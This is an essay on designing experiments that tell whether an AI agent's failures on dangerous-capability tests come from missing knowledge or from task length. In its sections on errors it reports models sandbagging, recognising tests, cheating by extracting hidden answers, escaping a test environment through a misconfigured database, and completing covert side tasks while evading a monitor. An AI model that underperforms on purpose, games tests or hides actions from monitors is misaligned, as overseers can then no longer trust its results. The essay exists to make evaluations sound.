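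A robot would be less likely than a person to correct a bad instruction. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments. AutoDNA doesn't yet fully replace a technician's manual work, because people built it, prepared its reagents and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved no living cells.

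The expert coach should at first communicate only by chat, as the AI does. If novices do well with this coach, they were able to do the bench work and the AI's help was falling short. Another group could have a coach standing beside them. If that group succeeds where the chat group fails, the novices needed something that text doesn't convey well, which is a fair working test for tacit knowledge. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which hints at such a need.

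A coach also remembers what the novice did last week, so the coached group's results can't show whether the AI gave wrong advice or lost track of earlier work. The last row is meant to separate the two. Staff give each participant correct materials at the start of every stage, and the AI advises on that stage only. Everyone attempts every stage, and the evaluator counts the people who pass them all. Multiplying the average pass rates, as in the product test for agents, would give too low a figure because people who pass one stage tend to pass the others.

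The cloning task would be a good place to start. The evaluator could tell half of a new AI group which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. If the 41% success rate holds for everyone, about 32 people in a group of 77 would succeed instead of 12. If only 15 did, manual skill would be the main obstacle.

Testing each stage separately also takes fewer people. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% on all the core tasks would normally take about 320 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 40% to 60% on one stage would take about 97. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model with people already recruited is fairly easy, but adding groups of this size would still require recruiting many more participants.

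### Harmless organisms as stand-ins

None of these groups needs to work with anything dangerous. Hong and colleagues used a harmless strain of bacteria, a virus that doesn't cause disease, and human cells that they had screened for infections. They also kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that the products of different tasks didn't combine into something hazardous.

A stand-in task has to make demands on the person similar to those of the hazardous work. Biosecurity experts can compare the two on paper by the number of manual steps, the length of the waits, how much error each step tolerates, and how clearly a failure shows. Active Site says its virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so novices who succeed with it might fail at something harder. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But a person with a real purpose might practise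 for much longer than eight weeks, and Jia and colleagues estimate that a few more months would be enough to learn many of the skills these novices lacked.

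## Errors that can mislead every design

An agent that refuses a task scores zero, just as it would if it lacked a fact or lost track of its progress. Refusal is one of several sources of error that can distort any of the experiments described so far, whether the evaluator supplies a fact, restarts a run or adds a human helper. Most of these errors bias the result in a predictable direction, so the evaluator can work out which conclusion is at risk.

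### Refusals and safety filters

AI companies train their models to refuse hazardous requests, and some also use filters that stop a run when its content looks dangerous. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its hacking tests with the safeguards off, but only about as good with them on. An evaluator who tested only the safeguarded versions would have missed the improvement.

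Refusals can look like either a horizon limit or a knowledge gap. A filter that wrongly stops 1% of steps lets 90% of 10-step runs through but only 45% of 80-step runs, the same decline that a 1% chance of error at each step would produce. If the model always refuses one particular step, it seems to lack the technique for that step.

Hints can also cause refusals by making a task's purpose clearer. Suppose an agent refuses 10% of runs without a hint and succeeds in 20% of the rest. With the hint, it refuses 60% of runs and succeeds in 60% of the rest. Its overall success rate rises only from 18% to 24%, although the hint tripled its success rate in the runs it attempted.

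For each condition, the evaluator should report the share of runs the agent refused, its success rate across all runs, and its success rate across the runs it attempted. The success rate across attempted runs can be too high if the agent refuses the hardest tasks most often. The evaluator should also count partial refusals. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, AISI found that the model never fully refused to help with AI safety research but partially refused in 11.1% of cases.

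Another way to check for refusals is to give the agent a harmless task with the same number of steps and the same tools. If the agent does much better on the harmless task, refusals may explain the gap. But the hazardous task may also require knowledge that the harmless one doesn't, so the comparison is most reliable for steps that use the same technique in both.

Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic did this for some of its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, but its *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company suspects that the helpful-only version's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the standard version's. Developers could measure how much ability was lost in the change by running both versions on harmless tasks.

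### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also attempt a task but deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Supplying facts or shortening the task may then make no difference, and the evaluator could conclude that the model is far from dangerous.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that had not been trained to underperform. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

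Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of the underperforming models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so a gain after training doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. The model may have lacked knowledge that the demonstration supplied. Taylor and colleagues also warn that performance may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform than in models that do so deliberately without such training.

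Recent audits found little sign of sandbagging. Anthropic checked 850 Opus 5 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and an AI grader flagged 18 for possible sandbagging or general strangeness. In 16 of those, the model had found a way to get extra points from the grader but declined to use it because it considered this cheating. A similar check of 800 Mythos 5.1 transcripts also found no sandbagging that would have affected the results. These audits are only mildly reassuring, since they relied on reading transcripts, one of the methods that failed in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

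### Solutions in the training data

If a model's training data contained the solution to a task, the agent may start with facts that it couldn't have found for itself. This hides a knowledge gate, because a hint that supplies those facts then makes little difference. For example, a hint might raise an agent's success rate from 60% to 65% on an old task, but from 15% to 65% on a new task of the same kind.

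Contamination tends to make task length look like the main obstacle. An agent that remembers a solution already has the knowledge it needs, but it must still carry out every step, so most of the difficulty that comes from length remains.

Release dates provide a simple check for memorisation. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a blog post, points out that the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad opened on March 21, after the model's training data ended. Opus 4.8 therefore can't have memorised the answers, and it scored 96.7, compared with 69.3 for its predecessor. But a test can soon end up in the training data of newer models. Opus 5 came out two months later with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so it could have been trained on the same exam.

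A new task may also closely resemble the tasks a model was trained on. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and the model did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models. In its statement in Anthropic's system card, METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had trained these models specifically for tasks like this.

The safest approach is to write new tasks and keep them private. The evaluator can also change the names, network layout and order of clues in a published task without making it harder. A sharp drop in success on the altered task would suggest that the agent had been relying on memory.

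### Faulty tools and scaffolds

Different kinds of fault can be mistaken for different constraints. If a connection drops at random on 1% of commands, long runs are the most likely to fail, and the agent appears to be limited by task length. If the scaffold lacks a tool that one step requires, every run stops at that step, and the agent appears to lack knowledge.

The way an agent uses its tools can cause the same confusion. In one of the web challenges by Irregular and Wiz, the agents had to find a folder that its owner had left open to the internet. Experienced testers would use standard software for this, but the agents wrote their own lists of likely names and failed whenever the list left out the right one. Telling them the name would have solved the problem, which would suggest that they had lacked a fact. But telling them to use the standard software might also have solved it, without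 revealing anything about the target.

An experienced human tester solved every challenge before Irregular gave them to the agents. This confirms that the tasks are possible, but to find faults in the scaffold, the tester has to use the same tools and permissions as the agent. Replaying a known solution through the scaffold several times would also reveal occasional faults.

The evaluator can then improve the scaffold and see which failures remain. Anthropic reports that better scaffolding and prompting partly fixed Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in biology, but that gaps in its knowledge and its ability to produce new ideas persisted despite sustained effort. This is some evidence of a knowledge constraint, but the judgement is qualitative, and a better scaffold might have helped more.

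### Recognising a test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. AISI asked Opus 5 to distinguish records of real use from synthetic copies, and it chose correctly in 95% of pairs, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Yet Opus 5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. AISI attributes this low rate mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic, but can't rule out that the model recognised some tests without saying so.

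Internal measurements suggest that models represent the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that read the internal activity of six models while they processed prompts. For every model, the classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

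Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks should specify which kind of awareness was measured.

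If a model suspects it is being tested, the direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. The model might hold back, or it might attempt something it would refuse to do for a real user. Anthropic found runs in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 complied with a request even though its internal activity suggested that it took the situation to be fake and a test of whether it would refuse.

If test awareness affects every condition equally, it matters less when the evaluator compares them. But a prompt with a hint that lists every flaw on a website probably looks more like a test than one that gives only an address. To check for this, the evaluator can present each condition both as a declared exercise and as realistic work. If the hint helps equally in both, test awareness probably isn't responsible for its effect.

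### Cheating and the measured horizon

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. In some runs, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, or used its submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR (2026) counts as cheating these and any other attempts to raise the score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking the task's rules. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same basic scaffold.

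| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 20 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

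Counting cheating as failure makes the measured horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success makes the horizon too long, because a model that cheats can get the answer without the hours of work the task was meant to test. Discarding the runs also makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, because this removes failures. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

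Cheating can also hide the effect of a hint. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may differ between runs with and without the hint. Suppose an agent without the hint succeeds honestly in 10% of runs and by cheating in 30%, and with the hint it succeeds honestly in 40% and by cheating in 5%. The hint quadruples honest success, but total success rises only from 40% to 45%.

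Comparisons between models have the same problem. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model's rate depends on the test, so an evaluator can't use a published rate to correct other results.

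Real attackers have no reason to follow a test's rules, so some cheating is evidence of danger. When one of Irregular's agents ran out of ways to attack a website, it explored its own test environment, found a database that a configuration error had left open, and took the flag from there. Finding an unexpected way in is a useful skill for an attacker, but the agent hadn't exploited the flaw that the challenge was about.

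The evaluator should therefore keep separate counts of intended solutions, other routes that would exist in a real attack, and faults in the test. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench author, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating. Closing the loophole, as Irregular did, and then rerunning the task is more reliable than deciding afterwards how to count the runs.

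### Scores stuck at zero or near the top

If an agent scores 0% at every rung of an information ladder, the evaluator can't tell what is holding it back. Here are three imaginary agents that attempt a task with ten milestones:

| Why the agent fails | Success at every rung | Milestones reached with no hint | Milestones reached with the fullest hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a technique that no hint supplies | 0% | 2 | 6 in nearly every run |
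| It makes too many slips over a long task | 0% | 2 | Anywhere from 3 to 9 |
| A necessary tool doesn't start | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The hints helped the first two agents a great deal, but only the milestones show it, since neither agent finished.

A score of zero can also hide an improvement in the success rate itself. Suppose a hint raises an agent's chance of success tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts with the hint and 20 without it has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes in either set. More attempts would help, but finding an easier version of the task that the agent sometimes completes is often more efficient.

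An agent that already succeeds every time has no room to improve, so hints and shorter tasks will seem useless even though the agent may lack knowledge or endurance that a harder task requires. METR's time horizons have this problem because, according to The Decoder, METR designed only five of its 228 tasks to take 16 hours or longer. Small changes in performance on those tasks can change the estimate substantially.

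A ceiling can make a worrying result hard to interpret. On Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and partly because it used simulated people as the targets.

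### Tasks that are easy to score

Evaluators prefer tasks that a program can score because they need hundreds of runs. But these tasks also tend to suit AI models. METR found that Mythos 5.1, like other leading models, was especially strong when it had a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback, but was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. The likely reason for this gap, according to Newsroom America, is that developers can more easily train models on work that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics.

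Frequent feedback makes both constraints look weaker than they are, because it helps an agent catch slips and rule out wrong guesses. Even a flag at the end of a task affects the result. Irregular found that a definite endpoint kept agents working when they might otherwise have stopped after partial progress.

Mythos 5.1 made modest gains on Anthropic's automated biology tests, but experts who worked with it found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak questions without challenging them, and overlooked how errors add up over a long project. Those weaknesses were a major reason Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

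Simple scoring also leaves out an agent's ability to conceal what it does. In a version of the LinuxArena test, Anthropic gave agents an ordinary computing job and a harmful side task, while another model watched for suspicious behaviour. In the setting where Mythos 5.1 was hardest to catch, it completed the side task in about half its attempts but escaped detection in only about 22%. Scoring only completion would have more than doubled its score. However, the monitor could read everything the agent wrote, which the defender of a real network usually can't.

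To avoid choosing tasks by how easy they are to score, evaluators can ask experts to list everything the hazard requires. They can then sample tasks from the whole list, including open-ended search, concealment and physical work, and pay people to judge the tasks a program can't score. If they have to leave some out, the score covers only the abilities they tested.

### From a stand-in to the real hazard

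Evaluators can't ethically check a diagnosis by letting an agent cause the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual argument that if evaluators can't cause harm in a safe imitation of the hazard, an outside attacker won't be able to cause the real harm. The paper calls this naive because an attacker may put in much more effort than the evaluators.

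Extra effort can change the answer. An agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a thousand, provided the attacker can keep trying without alerting anyone. An attacker can also spend months looking for a fact that the evaluators didn't supply.

An agent may score lower on the real task than on the stand-in but fail for the same reason, or it may score the same on both and fail for different reasons. An evaluator who wants to know what limits the hazard therefore needs to compare the effects of the experiments on both tasks, as well as the scores.

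Suppose giving the agent a fact triples its success rate on a small test network, while halving the task's length makes no difference. The evaluator then tests a larger network and one with active defenders, recording a prediction before each test that the same pattern will appear. If it does each time, the diagnosis is more likely to apply to a real attack. If the fact stops helping once defenders are present, something else has become the obstacle, perhaps the agent's inability to avoid detection.

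Testing several models at each level of realism would also help. If the same models lack knowledge on both the small and the realistic network, the small one is a useful guide. If the models rank differently on the two, the small-network test is probably measuring something else.

Records of real misuse could provide a further check, because they show where agents needed help or gave up against targets that weren't designed as tests. But investigators mostly see the attackers who got caught, and those attackers may not be typical.

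## Combining the designs in one experiment

An evaluator who tries a hint, a shorter task or a fresh start alone can easily misread the result. Running all three on the same tasks lets the evaluator check each result against the others. A team can do this safely using the chain of made-up staff records described earlier, with one change to make the task test knowledge as well as length.

In the new version, each record gives the next machine's name in a code. The team invents a different code for every task, so no model can have learned it in training. An agent may work out the decoding rule by comparing records, or it may guess wrongly and log in to the wrong machine. Once it knows the rule, the remaining steps are routine.

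The team writes 24 of these tasks and runs each one at 10, 20 and 40 required steps, on a network of fixed size. At each number of steps, the agent gets one of three equally long texts: an explanation of some unrelated code, a partial hint identifying the part of the record that holds the code, or the full rule with an example. This makes nine conditions.

### The protocol

1. Test each kind of step alone, including decoding with the rule supplied. Replay a known solution to find faults in the tools.
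2. Try the whole task on a few spare tasks, adjust the prompts, and estimate how much success varies between tasks.
3. Write down the sample size, the analysis and the decision rule, and have someone outside the team approve them.
4. Run each task three times in every condition, which makes 648 runs. Allow three times the required number of steps and a matching number of tokens, whichever text the agent gets. Shuffle the order, so that a change to the model's service partway through affects all nine conditions.
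5. Split the 40-step version into four stages of 10 steps. Start fresh agents with the full rule at each later stage, three times per task. This adds 216 short runs.
6. Draw 12 failures at random from each corner of the three-by-three table. Two people label them without knowing the condition, and the team replays the runs they disagree about.
7. Count refusals and cheating separately, then apply the decision rule.

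Tool faults are worth checking for early because they can correlate closely with task difficulty. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes joint agent tests run by government institutes from several countries. A model that scanned the transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard hacking tasks, but in very few easy ones. A team could easily have mistaken that fault for missing knowledge. Failed runs also averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful ones, so a team that bases its budget on successful trial runs will run out of money.

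The trial runs should also show that the success rate has room to rise and fall, but keeping only the tasks an agent sometimes solves without help would discard those it always fails because it lacks a fact. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran several models about ten times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and found that on most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time.

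Looking at the two extreme conditions is safer. The agent should usually succeed on the shortest version with the full rule, and it shouldn't always succeed on the longest version without that rule. *InteractiveWorld* tested a perfect assistant and also confirmed that its simulated person completed no tasks without help.

The spare tasks must stay out of the final results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to keep 20% to 30% of items for the final test, which here would mean writing about 100 tasks. But it also says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage. For a task this simple, six spare ones may be enough. Agent tests are outside the document's scope, though it says many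 of its practices apply to them.

### Reading the nine success rates

Here are invented results for one agent:

| Information | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 24% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Partial hint | 48% | 36% | 24% | 36% |
| Full rule | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 51% | 38% | 25% | |

The averages at the edges show the main effects of knowledge and task length, both of which limit this agent's success. The full rule raises success from 18% to 60%, a factor of 3.3, and cutting the task from 40 steps to 10 raises it from 25% to 51%, a factor of 2.

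The team tests for an interaction with the ratio *R* from the two-by-two experiment. Giving the agent the full rule multiplies success by 3.3 at both 10 steps (80/24) and 40 steps (40/12), so *R* is 1. Without being given the rule, the agent seems to work it out in about three runs out of ten, however long the task is.

Changing a single success rate would change the interpretation. If the agent had succeeded in only 24% of the 40-step runs with the full rule, *R* would be 1.67, and the agent might be losing track of the rule in long runs. If it had instead succeeded in only 4% of the 40-step runs without help, *R* would be about 0.33, and early wrong guesses might be causing later mistakes.

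The other parts of the protocol should agree with the table. If the single-step tests showed 97.8% reliability, compounding alone would give 80%, 64% and 41% for the full-rule row, close to the table's 80%, 60% and 40%. If fresh agents passed each of the four stages 80% of the time, the product would be 41%, also close to the table's 40%. The agent's failures on longer tasks would then come from ordinary slips adding up, with no sign that it becomes less reliable during a run.

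### The regression

A regression uses all 648 runs at once and allows for some tasks being harder than others. A suitable one is

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁I + b₂L + b₃(I × L) + u

The left side is the log odds of success. *I* is 0 for the unrelated text and 1 for the full rule. The partial hint has its own pair of terms. *L* is the logarithm of length, measured in doublings from 20 steps, so it is −1, 0 or 1. The values below fit the invented table, ignoring differences between tasks.

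| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Log odds of success at 20 steps without the rule | −1.55 |
| b₁ | Change at 20 steps when the agent gets the rule | +2.0 |
| b₂ | Change with each doubling of length, without the rule | −0.41 |
| b₃ | How much more a doubling costs when the agent has the rule | −0.48 |
| u | How much easier or harder one task is than the average task | Varies by task |

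The interaction term b₃ isn't zero, although *R* is exactly 1, because the regression works with odds, and the full rule multiplies the odds of success by about 13 at 10 steps but by only 5 at 40. A team that used b₃ as its test would report an interaction that isn't present in the success rates. The team should instead convert the fitted odds back into success rates and calculate *R* from those.

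The last term, *u*, is the random effect for task, which stops the regression from treating three runs of one task as runs of three different tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a regression with the same kind of term for medical cases that a model had answered 20 times each. For data in which most tasks always pass or always fail, Luettgau and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. If the rule helps far more on some tasks than on others, the team should let b₁ vary by task too, or the regression will make the rule's effect look more certain than it is.

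### How many runs

Ten runs per condition provide little evidence. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs without a hint and 6 of 10 with one. If the hint had no effect, chance would still divide the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.37). GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had these same scores on AISI's 32-step range.

The number of independent runs *n* that each condition needs depends on the two success rates, *a* and *b*, that the team wants to tell apart. With *c* as their average,

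n = (1.96√(2c(1 − c)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 10% rate from a 40% rate takes (1.20 + 0.48)² / 0.09, or about 32 runs in each condition. Telling 30% from 60% takes about 42. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the first figure from 32 to about 54.

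Measuring an interaction takes several times more runs than measuring a main effect because it means comparing two differences, each with its own noise. If the hint adds 30 percentage points more at one length than at the other, the team needs about 64 runs in each of four conditions. If it adds only 15 points more, the team needs roughly 250. Telling an *R* of 1.67 from 1 in the invented example would take about 420. Most teams can't do that many runs, so they should plan to measure the main effects well and the interaction roughly.

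These are numbers of independent runs, and repeated runs of one task aren't independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction, which divides the number of runs by

1 + (r − 1)ρ

Here *r* is the number of runs per task, and ρ is how strongly runs of the same task resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same result). Even at a ρ of 0.1, groups of 25 related prompts are worth only 29% of their nominal number. Agents that always pass some tasks and always fail others will have a much higher ρ. At 0.5, the same 72 runs can be worth very different amounts:

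| Tasks | Runs of each | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 72 |
| 24 | 3 | 36 |
| 8 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 |

The protocol's 24 tasks therefore give each condition about 36 independent runs, just over the 32 it needs. The stricter false-alarm rate would require 36 tasks. Because every task appears in all nine conditions, the team can also compare conditions within each task, which cancels some of the shared noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons, with a confidence interval on each difference.

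The team has to estimate ρ from the trial runs, because it can't be inferred from an average score. In *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set their results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs of the same tasks make both estimates more precise, but they can't remove the uncertainty about whether these 24 tasks are typical. In the joint tests, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts, and going from five to ten made little difference.

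### The decision rule

Without a rule fixed in advance, a team can look through nine success rates, several labels and a regression until something supports the answer it expected. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks evaluators to state which analyses they specified beforehand and how they chose the smallest effect they could detect. For this experiment, the team could treat a factor of 1.5 as the smallest that matters and write down the following:

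- A constraint binds if relieving it multiplies average success by at least 1.5 and the whole 95% interval lies above 1.
- A constraint has no material effect if the whole interval lies below 1.5.
- In any other case, the result for that constraint is undetermined.

In the invented example, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 5.1 for the full rule and 1.4 to 2.9 for the shorter task, which gives a verdict of "both". The interval for *R* would be about 0.3 to 3.1, so the team can't say whether the two constraints interact.

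"Both" is also the right result to report when neither change helps alone but the two together do, which can happen when the agent starts near zero.

The team can conclude "neither" only if both effects are small, the condition with the full rule and the shortest task shows no material gain, success rates are not near zero or 100%, and it has ruled out refusals and broken tools. If the agent succeeds about 35% of the time in all nine conditions, something the experiment doesn't vary is probably limiting it, such as poor judgement at a step that no hint addresses.

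Luettgau and colleagues instead call two results different if their intervals don't overlap, equivalent if one interval lies wholly inside the other, and inconclusive if they overlap partly. The rule for equivalence is risky with few runs, because a very wide interval can contain almost any other. Five runs with a hint might give an interval from 15% to 85%, and the team would then conclude that the hint doesn't help, even though five runs are too few to tell. A fixed margin such as 1.5 avoids this, because a wide interval would extend above it.

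Anyone relying on an "undetermined" verdict should plan for the possibility that someone gives the agent a missing fact, because the lack of that fact may be all that stops it from causing harm.

### When the results conflict

| Result | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The hint helps only on long tasks | The short version is near its ceiling, or the hint mainly saves searching | Make the short version harder, and count the search steps |
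| The hint helps only on short tasks | The agent loses the hint, or another problem stops long runs | Repeat the hint just before the agent needs it |
| Fresh agents pass every stage, but the whole chain fails more often than the product predicts | The agent's history or its earlier work makes later stages harder | Start from the agent's own saved states, with and without the record of the run |
| The whole chain succeeds more often than the product predicts | Agents find other routes, or a good early choice helps at every stage | Count other routes separately |
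| The unrelated text helps as much as the rule | The extra text changes how the agent works | Add a condition with no text |
| Coders find missing knowledge, but the full rule doesn't help | The rule leaves something out, or the agent ignores it | Give a skilled person the same text, and check whether the agent used it |
| Single steps are reliable, but even 10-step runs fail | The agent can't put the steps in order | Supply a plan |

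When two parts of the protocol disagree, the team should give more weight to runs in which it made a change than to transcript labels, but it shouldn't discard the labels. If the verdict from the table is "knowledge" but the agent forgot a rule it had already worked out in 30 of the 48 coded failures, then the hint was probably supplying a fact the agent had lost. The team should then record the verdict as "undetermined" until it has run the next test.

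### Passing the results to a risk model

A risk model estimates how much harm attackers might do, and some use an AI's test scores as inputs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how these quantities would change with an AI's scores on *Cybench* and *BountyBench*.

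The invented agent completes the 40-step task 12% of the time alone and 40% of the time with the rule. If a real attack had the same pattern, a risk model that used 12% for every attacker would understate the chance of success by more than a factor of three for those who know the missing technique. A better one would use 12% for attackers who don't know the technique, 40% for those who do, and an estimate of how many are in each group.

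Rates from a stand-in can't go directly into such a model, because the stand-in's steps are much easier than an attack's. The ratios may carry over better, but the team would have to check them on more realistic tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

### When a verdict expires

A verdict should specify the model version, the scaffold, the budget and the date. The scaffold matters because it can change how models compare. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability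 of the model rankings by only about 0.1. The study did not examine causes of failure, but a scaffold that changes how models rank could well also change what limits their performance.

The date of a verdict matters even if the agent doesn't change, because someone may publish the missing technique. The part of the verdict about task length usually weakens gradually. If the invented agent's slips became half as common, its success with the full rule would rise to 89% at 10 steps and 64% at 40. Shortening the task would then multiply success by only 1.4, below the margin of 1.5, and the verdict would move from "both" towards "knowledge". METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for its time horizons. If endurance on this task grew at the same rate, slips would become half as common in that time.

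A team should repeat the test whenever the model, scaffold, tools or token limit changes, whenever relevant information becomes public, and otherwise about every three months. It can begin with the four corner cells of the table, which take 288 runs instead of 648, and run the rest only if the result in one of those cells has changed. To compare new results with earlier ones, the team needs the old prompts, settings and code, along with some new tasks in case the old ones have entered training data.
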